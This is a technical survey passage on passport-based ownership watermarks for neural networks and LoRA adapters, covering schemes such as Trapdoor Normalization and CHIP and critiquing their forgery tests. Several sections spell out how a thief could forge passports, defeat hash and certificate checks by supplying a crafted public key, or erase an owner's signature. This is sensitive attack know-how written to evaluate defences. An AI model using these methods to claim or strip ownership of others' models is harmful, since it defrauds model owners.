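Fan and colleagues had to drop batch normalization in their private schemes because it works badly when the same network runs both with passport factors and with ordinary ones. The data look very different in the two cases, so the layer's running averages mix them and don't fit either one well.

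Zhang and colleagues solve this with passport-aware normalization. Each normalization layer gets a second branch with its own mean μ₁, standard deviation σ₁ and factors. Training alternates between the branches. Afterwards, the owner removes the second branch and keeps it with the passport. Customers receive a network with ordinary batch normalization.

The second branch also contains a small network of two fully connected layers, which turns the averaged passport into the final factors:

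γ₁ = w₂ᵀ g(w₁ᵀ Avg(W ∗ P_γ)), and likewise for β₁ with P_β.

Here w₁ and w₂ are trainable weights and g is a simple non-linear function. The judge reads the signature from the signs of Avg(W ∗ P_γ), before this network is applied, and can read another from P_β. The signature therefore no longer determines the signs of the scale factors, which leaves the convolutional filters less constrained in learning the model's main task.

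The table shows how the change affects ResNet-18 when every normalization layer has a passport. In cells with two figures, the first is the accuracy for customers and the second is the accuracy in an ownership check.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No passport, batch normalization | 95.15% | 76.60% |
| Fan and colleagues, batch normalization | 21.99% / 10.60% | 1.90% / 3.10% |
| Fan and colleagues, group normalization | 92.46% / 91.46% | 67.19% / 64.51% |
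| Zhang and colleagues, batch normalization | 94.25% / 93.66% | 74.40% / 73.54% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the separate statistics. Giving the second branch its own mean and standard deviation raised customers' accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 2.05% to 73.84%, and adding the small network brought it to 74.40%. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020) made the same point, and two of them called the advance over Fan and colleagues incremental. One also objected that two branches at least double the computation needed for training. Zhang and colleagues found they could train the passport branch in 10% of the steps instead of half. On PointNet, a network that recognizes objects from points in space, this lowered accuracy in the ownership check only from 99.47% to 99.31%.

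An owner can recover most of the remaining lost accuracy by using fewer passports. With passports in only the last three normalization layers, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 76.22% on CIFAR-100. *CHIP* gives a more recent comparison, also with passports only in the last layers. There, passport-aware normalization matched an unprotected ResNet-18, averaging 71.83% against 71.69% over four datasets and two kinds of normalization, while Fan and colleagues' scheme averaged 66.08%. The accuracy of Fan and colleagues' scheme with batch normalization fell much less in this comparison, to 93.17% on CIFAR-10, so the 21.99% in the table is partly a result of putting passports throughout the network.

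Zhang and colleagues also report better resistance to forgery. They started from ten random passports and improved each by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the optimized passports averaged 44.00% accuracy for AlexNet and 41.23% for ResNet-18, compared with 62.88% and 54.37% for the same attack on Fan and colleagues' scheme. On CIFAR-100, an insider who flipped 10% of the signature bits got 6.21% accuracy, compared with 55.73% under the older scheme.

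These figures measure how hard it is to find a passport that works with the owner's second branch, which a thief never receives. Unless claimants have to commit to their branches before release, the thief can bring a different branch to court, one whose small network outputs the customers' factors that came with the stolen model. The comparison with the older scheme also shows how much the results depend on the attack used. Fan and colleagues reached 84% and 70% against their own networks, while Zhang and colleagues averaged 62.88% and 54.37%. The two teams put passports in different layers, and Fan and colleagues reported their best result rather than an average, but a reader who saw only the lower figures would think the older scheme much safer.

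### Passports in low-rank adapters

Large language models are too expensive for most people to train, so many developers publish adapters instead. The most popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W of the original model and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. If W has b rows and a columns, then B is b × r and A is r × a, with r often as low as 32. Developers have shared more than 100,000 LoRA adapters. These adapters have no normalization layer of their own to hold a passport.

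*SEAL* (Kim et al., 2025) places the passport, a fixed r × r matrix C, between the adapter's two matrices, B and A, so the adapted weights become W + BCA. The owner also chooses a second passport, C_p. Each training step uses one of the two passports at random, so B and A learn to work with both. Training needs no extra penalty, because the adapter can only work by passing its signals through the passport.

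Before release, the owner hides C. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, writes it as C = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal. The owner publishes

B′ = BU√Σ and A′ = √ΣVᵀA.

The product B′A′ equals BCA, so the adapter behaves the same, and it looks like any other pair of LoRA matrices. The owner keeps the second passport secret.

The owner can use the original B and A to recover C from a suspect adapter, but this proves nothing to a judge, because different factors can give the same product. If the matrices were single numbers and the published product were 12, the owner could claim it came from 3 × 2 × 2 and a thief could claim it came from 1 × 4 × 3. Oh and colleagues therefore use extraction only for an owner's private check. In a dispute, each claimant must submit B, A and two passports, C_a and C_b. The judge confirms that BC_aA equals the published product, then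 measures the model's accuracy with each passport. The claim succeeds if the two results differ by no more than a threshold.

Oh and colleagues argue that a thief can find one factorization but not a second passport that works with the same B and A. They prove that two different passports cannot give exactly the same product if B and A have full rank. But the check requires the two passports to give different adapters with similar accuracy, so the proof only rules out a case that would already fail the check. A thief can factor the published adapter, call the middle matrix C_a, and submit 1.001 × C_a as C_b. The second adapter differs from the first by 0.1%, so its accuracy is almost identical, and the claim meets every written condition. The check needs to require a minimum distance between the two passports. Oh and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the original training data, but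 even with a minimum distance, a thief with some suitable data could try to train a distant C_b, which has only 1,024 numbers per adapted matrix when r is 32.

Their forgery test does not try either attack. They blend the owner's secret passport with a matrix from the adversary,

C_t = (1 − m)C_p + mC_adv,

and raise the share m from 0 to 1 while measuring accuracy on commonsense questions. (They write γ for this share.) On the three language models they tested, accuracy fell outside the threshold once m passed 0.6. They conclude that a forger needs a passport more than 60% similar to the secret one, although by their formula a blend with only 40% of it would pass. In either case, the test shows that an arbitrary matrix fails, like the random passports of 2019. A forger who chooses B, A and both passports has no reason to imitate C_p.

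Oh and colleagues set each threshold to the gap between the owner's results with the two genuine passports, which was 0.5 percentage points for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.3 for Gemma-2B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B. A less successful training run leaves a larger gap, which gives a forger a looser threshold to meet.

On most tasks, the passports lower accuracy little, if at all. On commonsense questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged between 82.73% and 83.78% with them, depending on the kind of matrix, and 81.67% with plain LoRA. On tasks that combine images and text, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 63.1%. Training LLaMA-2-7B with passports took 19.6 hours instead of 12.

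*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the construction to machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data from a model. Each passport makes the adapter forget something different, such as one class of images, and an auditor extracts the passport to confirm which version the owner released. The auditor must receive B and A before the release, because an owner who supplied them afterwards could choose a factorization that yields whichever passport the auditor expects.

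## How substitute passports were found with little data

Passports protect a network only if nobody can find a second set of scale and bias factors that also keeps it accurate. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found such sets for AlexNet and ResNet-18, usually with a tenth of the training data. They count a substitute passport as valid if it differs enough from the genuine one and the network passes the fidelity test with it. They don't put a number on either threshold, so whether a forgery succeeds depends on where the judge sets them.

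### Why ordinary training gets stuck

The thief has the network's weights but not the scale and bias factors in the passport layers. The obvious approach, which Chen and colleagues call the plain attack, is to put an ordinary normalization layer in each gap, set every scale factor to 1 and every bias to 0, and train only these numbers. A typical signature has about as many negative signs as positive ones, so about half the scale factors start with the opposite sign to the owner's. Training seldom moves a scale factor across zero, as Fan and colleagues found when they retrained their networks, so many of these factors keep the wrong sign.

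Chen and colleagues first checked whether other combinations of signs could work. They took a ResNet-18 with one passport layer of 64 scale factors, started the factors at various mixtures of +1 and −1, and trained on all of CIFAR-10. Accuracy returned to about 94.70%, the figure for the genuine passport, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. They write that they "fine-tune the model", so the other weights may also have changed. If they did, the experiment doesn't show that the original weights work with a second set of factors. The main attack keeps those weights fixed.

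### One block per channel or one per layer

To help the scale factors across zero, Chen and colleagues add a small trainable network, or block, after the scale factors of each passport layer. It turns the list of scale factors γ into a new list γ″, which the layer then uses:

γ″ = γ + W₂ᵀg(W₁ᵀγ + b₁) + b₂.

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are trainable, and g is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. If a scale factor is 1 and the block adds −1.4, the layer uses −0.4, while the original factor can stay at 1 throughout.

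In the per-channel version, every scale factor has its own block with ten hidden units, which adds 31 trainable parameters per channel. In the collective version, a single block processes all of a layer's scale factors together. It has one hidden unit for every eight channels, so a layer with 256 channels gets 32 hidden units and 16,672 trainable parameters.

The chain rule suggests why the collective version works better. For a small training step of size η, the scale factors change by approximately

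Δγ″ ≈ −η JJᵀ∇L.

Here ∇L measures how the network's error depends on each scale factor in γ″, and J measures how each of those factors depends on each trainable number. With per-channel blocks, JJᵀ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are at least 1, so each factor moves in the same direction as in the plain attack and at least as far. With a collective block, the matrix also has nonzero entries off the diagonal. A scale factor that has almost no effect on the error can still move, because training adjusts weights it shares with other factors.

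### Results on CIFAR-10

The thief had 5,000 training images, 10% of the total. Each cell in the last two columns gives the accuracy followed by the bit dissimilarity rate, the share of signs that differ from the owner's.

| Network | Passport layers | Genuine passport | Per-channel blocks | Collective blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 90.20% | 89.54% / 16.00% | 90.26% / 24.67% |
| AlexNet | 5 | 88.88% | 82.49% / 27.95% | 88.20% / 80.30% |
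| ResNet-18 | 1 | 94.89% | 93.85% / 3.13% | 94.94% / 25.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30% | 88.96% / 44.59% | 92.87% / 38.55% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81% | 83.92% / 36.52% | 92.11% / 46.79% |

With collective blocks, the forged factors never reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 2.7 percentage points. That drop would fall within even the 3-point margin that Fan and colleagues set for AlexNet, which is much stricter than the 20-point margin they set for ResNet-18.

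The per-channel attack on ResNet-18 with one passport layer recovered 62 of the owner's 64 signs, although the attacker had never seen the signature. The weights evidently contain a good deal of information about which signs work with them. This is a poor result for an attacker who wants their own signature, because the recovered one is nearly identical to the owner's.

The 80.30% for AlexNet is also suspicious. Fan and colleagues' version of the network has 1,152 scale factors across its five layers, and two unrelated signatures of that length would almost always differ in 45% to 55% of their bits. The forged signature is therefore largely a reversal of the owner's, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. The result for the eighteen-layer ResNet-18, where 46.79% of the signs differ, is closer to what a thief would want.

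### How much data the thief needs

Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of images, using an AlexNet with five passport layers and a ResNet-18 with ten.

| Images | AlexNet on CIFAR-10, plain attack | AlexNet on CIFAR-10, collective blocks | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, plain attack | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, collective blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.62% | 88.16% | 70.73% | 73.26% |
| 2,000 | 73.48% | 86.30% | 62.81% | 71.42% |
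| 1,000 | 64.82% | 84.22% | 53.91% | 70.12% |

The genuine passport gives 75.05% accuracy for this ResNet-18. For AlexNet, its accuracy is listed as 90.20% here but 88.88% in the earlier experiment, so the loss with 5,000 images is either 2.0 or 0.7 points, depending on which figure is the baseline.

The blocks help most when data are scarce. With 5,000 images, even the plain attack, which adds no blocks, reached 70.73% on CIFAR-100, whereas Fan and colleagues' reverse-engineering attack reached at most 38% with the whole training set. The two experiments placed passports in different layers, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many signs the plain attack changed, so it may partly have recovered the owner's signature. Still, a gap this large suggests that the 2019 search fell well short of the best available factors. The plain attack would also pass the 20-point margin for ResNet-18.

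A thief may have similar images but none from the owner's training set. To test this case, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave the thief the remaining 10,000. Accuracy fell only from 93.12% to 92.17%, with 91.77% of the signs different. But the thief had a quarter as many images as the owner, a larger share than in the other tests. With 4,000 images, or 10%, the forged factors gave 90.07%, a loss of 3.05 points. The corresponding loss was 1.43 points when the thief's images came from the owner's training set.

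The attack was weaker on Caltech-256. With passports in the last ten layers of ResNet-18, accuracy dropped from 55.43% to 47.85%. This 7.58-point drop is well above the "less than 2%" that Chen and colleagues give in their abstract, though still within a 20-point margin. A tenth of the training set contains only about ten pictures for each of the 256 object categories, compared with 500 per category for CIFAR-10, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Accuracy also dropped less with fewer passport layers, by 2.11 points with five and 4.40 with seven.

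The blocks were essential in the ten-layer case, where the thief reached about 25% accuracy without them. In a separate run, adding blocks to four, six, eight and then all ten layers raised accuracy to 28.99%, 38.50%, 42.58% and 47.07%. Making the blocks deeper did not help. On CIFAR-10, a collective block with two layers of weights gave 92.24% accuracy and one with three gave 86.85%. Replacing the leaky ReLU with other common activation functions changed the result by less than half a point.

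### Watermarks without passports

Chen and colleagues adapted the collective block to three schemes that do not use passports: Uchida's, DeepSigns and Greedy Residuals. In each case, the thief had 10% of the training data and chose a new 256-bit signature.

| Scheme | Where the owner's bits are | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bits different from the owner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Weights of the third convolutional layer | 90.11% | 89.77% | 45.31% |
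| DeepSigns | Activations before the last linear layer | 91.30% | 91.15% | 37.5% |
| Greedy Residuals | Weights of the first convolutional layer | 54.98% | 54.37% | 49.22% |

The forged signature matched at 100% every time, but these attacks change the model. According to Chen and colleagues' supplement, the thief attacks Uchida's scheme by retraining the watermarked layer together with the added block and freezing the rest. For DeepSigns, the thief retrains the normalization factors before the watermarked activations. Both are cases of overwriting, and a judge could compare the two parties' models for traces of it. A thief has little reason to retrain anything against Uchida's scheme, because Fan and colleagues had already forged a key for it in 50 seconds without changing the weights.

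The Greedy Residuals result is harder to interpret. The main paper says the thief also trained the watermarked parameters, but the supplement says the thief trained only the block and the factors of the following normalization layer. Those factors cannot change bits that the judge reads from the convolutional weights. If the supplement is right, the 100% match must come from reading the signature somewhere else.

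### From forged factors to a passport

Chen and colleagues define success in terms of passports, but their algorithm outputs only scale factors and biases for each layer. A judge who follows Fan and colleagues' procedure inserts a passport and computes the factors from it, so the thief would have no passport for the judge to insert.

For most layers, the thief can work out a passport afterwards by solving the same kind of linear equations that turn the customers' factors into a passport.

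The first layer of ResNet-18 is an exception. Each weight in a filter affects the filter's scale factor only through the average of the passport values that it meets as the filter slides over the passport. In Fan and colleagues' version, this layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each (3 × 3 filters over three color channels), so a passport of any size provides only 27 averages to produce 64 scale factors. For most lists of 64 factors, no passport gives exactly those values. All the ResNet-18 results in the first table include this layer, because Chen and colleagues placed passports from the first layer onwards. A thief could search directly for 27 averages that keep the network accurate, but Chen and colleagues did not try this. The AlexNet results don't have this problem, since each filter in its first layer has 75 weights.

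Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Steganographic Passport*, also describe the attack as making up the factors and then deducing passport images from them. They say a hash check prevents this. They repeated the attack with per-channel blocks against Fan's and Zhang's schemes, on two networks and four datasets. The forged signature matched at 100% in all sixteen cases, and about half its bits differed from the owner's.

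Their attacker was stronger because it had stolen the owner's verification branch as well as the released model. The attack also seems to have altered the released model. Under Fan's scheme, AlexNet's accuracy for customers on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.80% to 26.54% after the attack. These matches therefore don't show that a thief could forge a passport for an unchanged model.

### Could a judge reject the added network?

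In Chen and colleagues' attack, the thief can discard the blocks after training. Banning the blocks would therefore mainly exclude honest owners who use passport-aware normalization, because their evidence includes a small two-layer network.

That network gives a forger a great deal of freedom. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the judge reads the signature before the small network, so the thief can begin with any passport that has a suitable signature. Let h be the output of the small network's hidden layer for this passport, and let γ* be a list of scale factors that works. The thief can pick the first set of weights at random and set the second to

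w₂ = hγ*ᵀ/(hᵀh).

The network's output is then w₂ᵀh = γ*, as required. The biases add a second equation of the same kind, but there are normally still many solutions. Once the thief has γ*, the thief doesn't need to train anything, and can use the factors in the customers' version of the model as γ*.

*CHIP* adds a direct connection from the passport to the factors, so that a slightly wrong passport does more damage. A forger who controls the small network can cancel this contribution by subtracting it from the target. *CHIP* uses a similar freedom to give every customer a different passport. The owner adjusts the small network and a copy of the passport for 5,000 steps, without any training data. In a test with five customers, each model was about as accurate as an unprotected one when used with its own passport, but its accuracy fell below 21% with any other customer's. The passports had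 almost nothing in common. A thief could adjust a branch in the same way, so *CHIP* depends on its hash check to reject the forgery.

Designers could leave out the small network instead of having owners commit to it before release. When Cui and colleagues removed it from their own scheme, ResNet-18 lost 0.42 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.19 on Caltech-256. Leaving it out is not enough alone, because a thief facing Fan and colleagues' original formula can still solve the linear equations.

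### Two suggested remedies

Chen and colleagues end with two ideas they did not test. One is to put the passport layers at random positions, with the randomness "controlled by a secret key". Their thief finds these layers by looking for missing factors, so secret positions would help only if nothing in the stolen copy revealed them.

The other is to embed the signature in activations, the numbers a layer passes on when the network processes an input, instead of in the weights. The next layer can extract useful features only if a statistic of these activations stays within a restricted range. Chen and colleagues suggest that this statistic "could be unique for a given signature", which might make a substitute harder to find. Cui and colleagues later built a scheme that works at the activation level. But DeepSigns already stores its watermark in activations, and Chen and colleagues' own attack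 replaced it, lowering accuracy by 0.15 points. Any added protection would therefore have to come from tying the statistic to the signature.

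## Deriving the signature from the passport with a hash

A forger who chooses the signature after reading the model can claim whatever bits the model gives. Liu, Weng and colleagues' scheme, Trapdoor Normalization, removes this choice by requiring the signature to be the hash of the passport. Any change to the passport then changes the signature that the judge expects to read. Craver and colleagues similarly proposed that an image's owner derive the watermark from the hash of the original picture.

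### Embedding and checking the hash

The owner first chooses a passport and hashes it. Liu, Weng and colleagues use MD5, an old hash function with a 128-bit output. The owner then replaces each 0 in the hash with −1 to get the signature ξ, which stays fixed throughout training.

As in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the network trains with one set of factors for customers and another for disputes, but the small network now starts from each filter's largest output over the passport instead of its average. The signature still comes from the average. Training minimizes

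L_customer + L_passport + Σᵢ max(0.1 − ξᵢ Avg(W ∗ P_γ)ᵢ, 0).

The first two terms measure the network's errors with each set of factors. The third is Fan and colleagues' sign loss, except that ξ comes from the hash instead of a text.

Each training step runs the network twice, once per set of factors. The layers before the first passport layer give the same output both times, so the second run can reuse the stored output. According to Liu, Weng and colleagues, this cuts the extra training time to less than half that of earlier passport schemes.

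In a dispute, the judge runs the usual fidelity test, reads the signature from the model, hashes the passport and compares the two strings.

A thief who leaves the weights alone can still solve linear equations for a passport that yields any signs they like, but the hash of that passport will be an unrelated string. The chance that at least k of n unrelated bits match is at most about

2⁻ⁿ (en/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

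For a 320-bit signature and a 90% match, this gives 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. That figure is too low if all 320 bits come from one MD5 hash, because only 128 of them can be independent. With 128 bits, the formula gives about 10⁻²¹. Researchers can also easily construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. This does not help a thief who must match a hash the owner has already fixed, but a new design has no reason to use MD5. Cui and colleagues' scheme and *CHIP* both use the newer SHA-512.

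### How Trapdoor Normalization performed

Customers lose almost no accuracy under the scheme. Averaged over four datasets and two kinds of normalization, AlexNet reached 67.08% with the watermark and 67.24% without it, while ResNet-18 reached 72.47% with it and 71.59% without. Accuracy in an ownership check is sometimes lower than what customers get. For AlexNet on Caltech-256, it was 41.27% with the genuine passport and 44.89% in the customers' version. A judge who took the customers' accuracy as the target and applied Fan and colleagues' 3-point margin would reject the real owner.

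Liu, Weng and colleagues tried 800 random images as passports, and none came close to passing. The best gave a VGG-11 network 37.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.86% with the genuine passport.

They also ran the leaked-passport attack, but only against the two older schemes. For their own scheme, they rely on the probability bound. In all sixteen tests, the forged passport reproduced the owner's signature perfectly and lowered accuracy by at most 1.24 points. The forged passports were not similar to the genuine ones, with cosine similarities between −0.02 and −0.53.

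The hash check is only useful if the owner's signature can still be read after the stolen model is modified. Liu, Weng and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on other datasets and still recovered between 90.56% and 100% of the signature. Others got worse results with the same scheme. For ResNet-18 with batch normalization, retrained from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, Liu, Weng and colleagues measured a match of 97.53%, while Cui and colleagues measured 56.05%, barely better than chance. Cui and colleagues put passports in five layers instead of three, which may explain part of the gap. *CHIP* reports an average of 87.37% for AlexNet. A judge who accepts a claim only when fewer than 5% of the bits are wrong would reject many of these genuine claims.

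### One signature for many customers

With an ordinary hash, each new passport needs a new signature, so an owner who wanted a different passport for every customer would have to train a new network for each one. *CHIP* avoids this with a chameleon hash. *Telling the Story of Chameleon Hash Functions* (Derfoufi, Dehez-Clementi and Deneuville, 2026) describes these functions as hashes with a trapdoor that allows authorized changes while still protecting against outsiders. Someone with the secret key can find many inputs with the same hash, but finding even two is infeasible for anyone else.

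The original design, by Krawczyk and Rabin, shows how this works. The owner picks a secret number k and publishes g and y = gᵏ, calculated in a system where nobody can feasibly recover k from y. The hash of a message m with an accompanying number r is

h = gᵐyʳ = gᵐ⁺ᵏʳ.

Anyone can compute h from the public values. To replace m with a new message m′, the owner sets r′ = r + (m − m′)/k, which leaves the exponent unchanged. For example, if k = 3, m = 4 and r = 5, the exponent is 4 + 3 × 5 = 19. To change the message to 7, the owner sets r′ = 5 + (4 − 7)/3 = 4, and the exponent is still 7 + 3 × 4 = 19.

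In *CHIP*, m is the SHA-512 hash of the passport for the scale factors, and the bits of h form the signature. The owner's r, which *CHIP* calls the licensor certificate, is a short text such as "Copyright to Alice" written as a number. For each customer, the owner creates a new passport and calculates the r′ that gives the same signature. This r′ is the customer's certificate, and it decodes to gibberish. Creating the models, passports and certificates for five customers took about six and a half minutes for AlexNet and ten for ResNet-18 on one graphics card.

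With *CHIP*'s direct connection from the passport, the formula for the scale factors becomes

γ = Shrink(P_γ) + N(Avg(W ∗ P_γ)).

N is the small network from earlier schemes. Shrink reduces the passport itself to one number per channel. Without the Shrink term, one customer's model reached 92.51% accuracy with another customer's passport.

The connection gives the owner less control over customers than it seems to, because the factors do not depend on the image being classified. A customer can compute them once, save them as constants and pass on a model that needs no passport. *CHIP* traces a leak by trying each customer's passport on the leaked model. If the leaked model lacks the small network, the owner has to supply one. All customers have the same convolutional weights, so every customer's own network and passport should then work.

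Customers who compare certificates may be able to do more damage. Derler, Samelin and Slamanig explain in *Bringing Order to Chaos* that with some chameleon hashes, anyone who sees a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash, can calculate the secret key. In the example, the two pairs give k = (4 − 7)/(4 − 5) = 3. *CHIP* cites Krawczyk and Rabin's design, which has this weakness, and any two *CHIP* customers hold a collision between them. With the key, they could issue a valid certificate for any passport. *CHIP* also proposes using passports and certificates as logins for a cloud service, and its test correctly rejected 300 forged logins. But each forgery contained a random passport, a random certificate or both, so the test did not cover customers who pool their certificates. Derler and colleagues give a construction in which seeing some collisions does not help anyone find new ones.

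### The judge's four tests

A claimant under *CHIP* must pass four tests:

1. **Fidelity.** The suspect's model exceeds a minimum accuracy with the claimant's passport.
2. **Signature.** The signature match rate is above 95%.
3. **Hash.** The hash match rate, computed from the passport and the certificate, is also above 95%.
4. **Licensor.** The certificate decodes to a meaningful copyright text.

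Customers can pass the first three tests but not the fourth, because their certificates are gibberish. The fourth test also limits what customers could do with a stolen key. If they chose the text "Copyright to Bob", the formula would determine the value of m, and they would need a passport with that SHA-512 hash.

However, the third test is only as good as the judge's control over the public key. *CHIP* lists what the claimant hands over: the passport, the certificate, the signature and the passport branch. The public key is not on the list. If the thief may supply it, Krawczyk and Rabin's formula gives them a way through all four tests. For a network with one passport layer, the thief can proceed as follows:

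1. Pick a possible hash value T and solve the linear equations for a passport whose signs spell out T.
2. Set the small network to output the scale and bias factors that customers already use, so the model keeps its accuracy.
3. Let r be "Copyright to Bob" and m the hash of the passport.
4. Present the public key y = (T/gᵐ)^(1/r).

The chameleon hash is then gᵐyʳ = gᵐ × T/gᵐ = T, as the judge expects. The thief does this without changing any weights, inverting a hash, or knowing the secret key for y. The judge can block this forgery by accepting only a public key that the claimant fixed before the model's release.

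### Forging with the genuine passport in hand

*CHIP* compares five schemes against an attacker who has the genuine passport and 30% of the training data, and who alters the passport but not the model. Forged passports reached a signature match rate of about 100% in every scheme. The table shows the hash match rates and AlexNet's accuracy with the forged passports.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 | Hash match rate |
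|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 89.45% | 65.27% | 68.51% | 41.27% | no hash |
| Zhang and colleagues | 89.38% | 67.49% | 70.87% | 41.53% | no hash |
| Liu, Weng and colleagues | 89.94% | 67.01% | 68.88% | 42.24% | 47–53% |
| Cui and colleagues | 90.91% | 67.52% | 70.54% | 41.78% | 49–52% |
| *CHIP* | 82.36% | 48.24% | 64.21% | 32.68% | 49–53% |

The forgeries are about equally accurate in all four schemes, so only the hash check separates the two older schemes from those of Liu, Weng and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues. The hash match rates near 50% confirm that, as expected, attackers cannot use gradient descent to control a hash's output.

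*CHIP*'s accuracy falls by 13.68% on average with a forged passport, because changes to the passport now directly affect the scale factors. With a wide margin, the fidelity test alone would still accept some forgeries. For AlexNet, the losses relative to the genuine passport were 9.12, 20.54, 7.48 and 12.14 points. A 3-point margin would reject all four forgeries, but the 20-point margin that Fan and colleagues set for ResNet-18 would accept three.

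The attacker in this experiment also left the owner's small network unchanged. An attacker who adjusted it together with the passport, as *CHIP* does for its customers, could avoid most of the loss but would still fail the hash test.

Training AlexNet with *CHIP* takes 3.71 times as long as training it without protection, and training ResNet-18 takes 3.35 times as long. Running the finished model with a passport takes about a third longer.

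### A new passport for a stolen model

Embedding a hash doesn't require inverting it. The owner picks a passport, hashes it and trains the weights until they produce the hash. A thief with the stolen model can do the same with a new passport. This is overwriting, since it changes the weights, but the thief starts from a fully trained network and only has to flip some signs.

Neither Liu, Weng and colleagues nor *CHIP* test this attack. The scripts published with *CHIP* cover random passports, leaked passports and fine-tuning.

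Cui and colleagues come closest. They also ran their 2024 version of Chen and colleagues' attack against Trapdoor Normalization, using 10% of the training data to retrain the model to fit a forged passport whose signature comes from the hash. These are the results with batch normalization:

| Network and data | Accuracy, genuine passport | Accuracy, forged passport | Customers' accuracy after the attack | Match with forged signature |
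|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.68% | 94.24% | 94.48% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.61% | 66.66% | 75.91% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-101 | 73.05% | 64.54% | 73.22% | 99.96% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 54.28% | 34.61% | 54.49% | 100% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.02% | 53.16% | 90.16% | 100% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.07% | 1.65% | 66.96% | 98.96% |
| AlexNet, Caltech-101 | 69.44% | 37.19% | 70.26% | 98.96% |
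| AlexNet, Caltech-256 | 44.82% | 0.28% | 44.14% | 95.31% |

In the first row, the forgery succeeds completely. The signature matches the hash, about half its bits differ from the owner's, and accuracy drops by less than half a point. Cui and colleagues require a perfect match, which the attack achieved in four of the eight cases. Under *CHIP*'s 5% tolerance, all eight signatures would pass.

Most of the forgeries would fail the fidelity test, the AlexNet ones badly. But the customers' version of each model stayed within two points of its accuracy before the attack, so the retrained weights are still good. The poor results come from the branch that the thief brings to court. If the thief is allowed to supply that branch's small network, they can set it to output the customers' factors and match the accuracy of the customers' version.

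A thief may not need to retrain the model. Each weight in a filter affects the signature only through the average of the passport values it multiplies. Suppose a filter has two weights, 0.6 and −0.8, and the thief picks a passport whose averages are 40 and 30. The filter's average output is 0.6 × 40 − 0.8 × 30 = 0, on the boundary between the two signs. The thief then hashes the passport. If the hash has a 1 in this position, they change the weights to 0.6016 and −0.7988, which gives 0.1. If it has a 0, they use 0.5984 and −0.8012, which gives −0.1. With larger passport values, the changes to the weights could be even smaller.

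The same trick should work in a real layer. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters with 2,304 weights each, which leaves at least 2,048 independent ways to choose averages that give zero for every filter. The thief can then embed any hash without training data, by changing the weights far too little to affect accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real network, and a judge could make it harder by limiting the size of the numbers in a passport. Even with ordinary passports, though, each filter has thousands of weights and needs to produce only one correct sign.

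Such small changes would normally leave the owner's signature intact. Both claims would then pass, and the judge would have to find out which passport came first.

*CHIP* is open to the same attack. The thief generates their own keys, writes "Copyright to Bob" as the certificate, and embeds the resulting hash just as an owner would. One experiment in *CHIP* tests a different forgery, though it may look like a test of this one. An attacker with the genuine passport and 30% of the data tried to forge passports for altered versions of the owner's signature, with between 0% and 100% of the bits flipped. On ResNet-18, the signature match rate stayed above 95% throughout. On AlexNet, it fell below 95% when the attacker flipped between 20% and 90% of the bits, but recovered at 100%, as expected, because reversing the sign of every number in the passport reverses every bit of the signature. Flipping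 even 10% of the bits reduced accuracy drastically, and the hash match rate stayed near 50%.

*CHIP* concludes that these claims "consistently fail" the hash test. They had to fail, because the attacker aimed for an edited copy of the owner's signature rather than the hash of the forged passport. The attacker also left the weights unchanged. The experiment shows that the owner's weights do not work well with a new signature, but a thief with a fresh passport would change the weights to suit it. *CHIP* does not repeat the 2024 retraining experiment, although Cui and Xu worked on both.

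### What the owner gives up

Under Fan and colleagues' scheme, an owner could write their name into the signs of the scale factors. In Trapdoor Normalization the signature is a hash, which looks random and doesn't identify the owner, so nothing in it exposes a thief who presents the genuine passport unchanged and passes every test. *CHIP* solves this with the licensor certificate, since a thief who copies "Copyright to Alice" only supports Alice's claim. An owner using Trapdoor Normalization could get a similar effect by choosing a picture of their name as the passport, because a thief could not edit the name without changing the hash.

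*CHIP* also objects that the signature is no longer private, because anyone with the passport can hash it. This loss is small, since in the older schemes anyone with the passport and the model could already read the signature from the signs.

Exposing the passport in court is a bigger problem. Liu, Weng and colleagues warn that under earlier schemes, an owner can prove ownership publicly only once, because anyone can then use the passport to forge another. Their hash prevents that forgery as long as the weights stay fixed, but a thief can still use the published passport to find the owner's signature in another stolen copy and erase it. For each filter, the thief can work out from the passport which way to move the weights to flip the sign, and the change may be small enough to leave accuracy intact. The removal tests for both schemes rely on retraining and pruning, which don't use the passport.

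## Moving the signature to secret positions or to activations

Chen and colleagues proposed placing passport layers at secret positions or embedding the signature in activations, but they tested neither remedy. Yao and colleagues and Cui and colleagues have since built and tested similar schemes.

### How much a secret position hides

ResNet-18 has at most 18 places for a passport layer. An owner who uses five of them can choose among

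18! / (5! × 13!) = 8,568

arrangements, which amounts to about 13 bits of secrecy. Nine layers allow the most arrangements, but even then there are only 48,620, or just under 16 bits. Cryptographic keys normally have at least 128.

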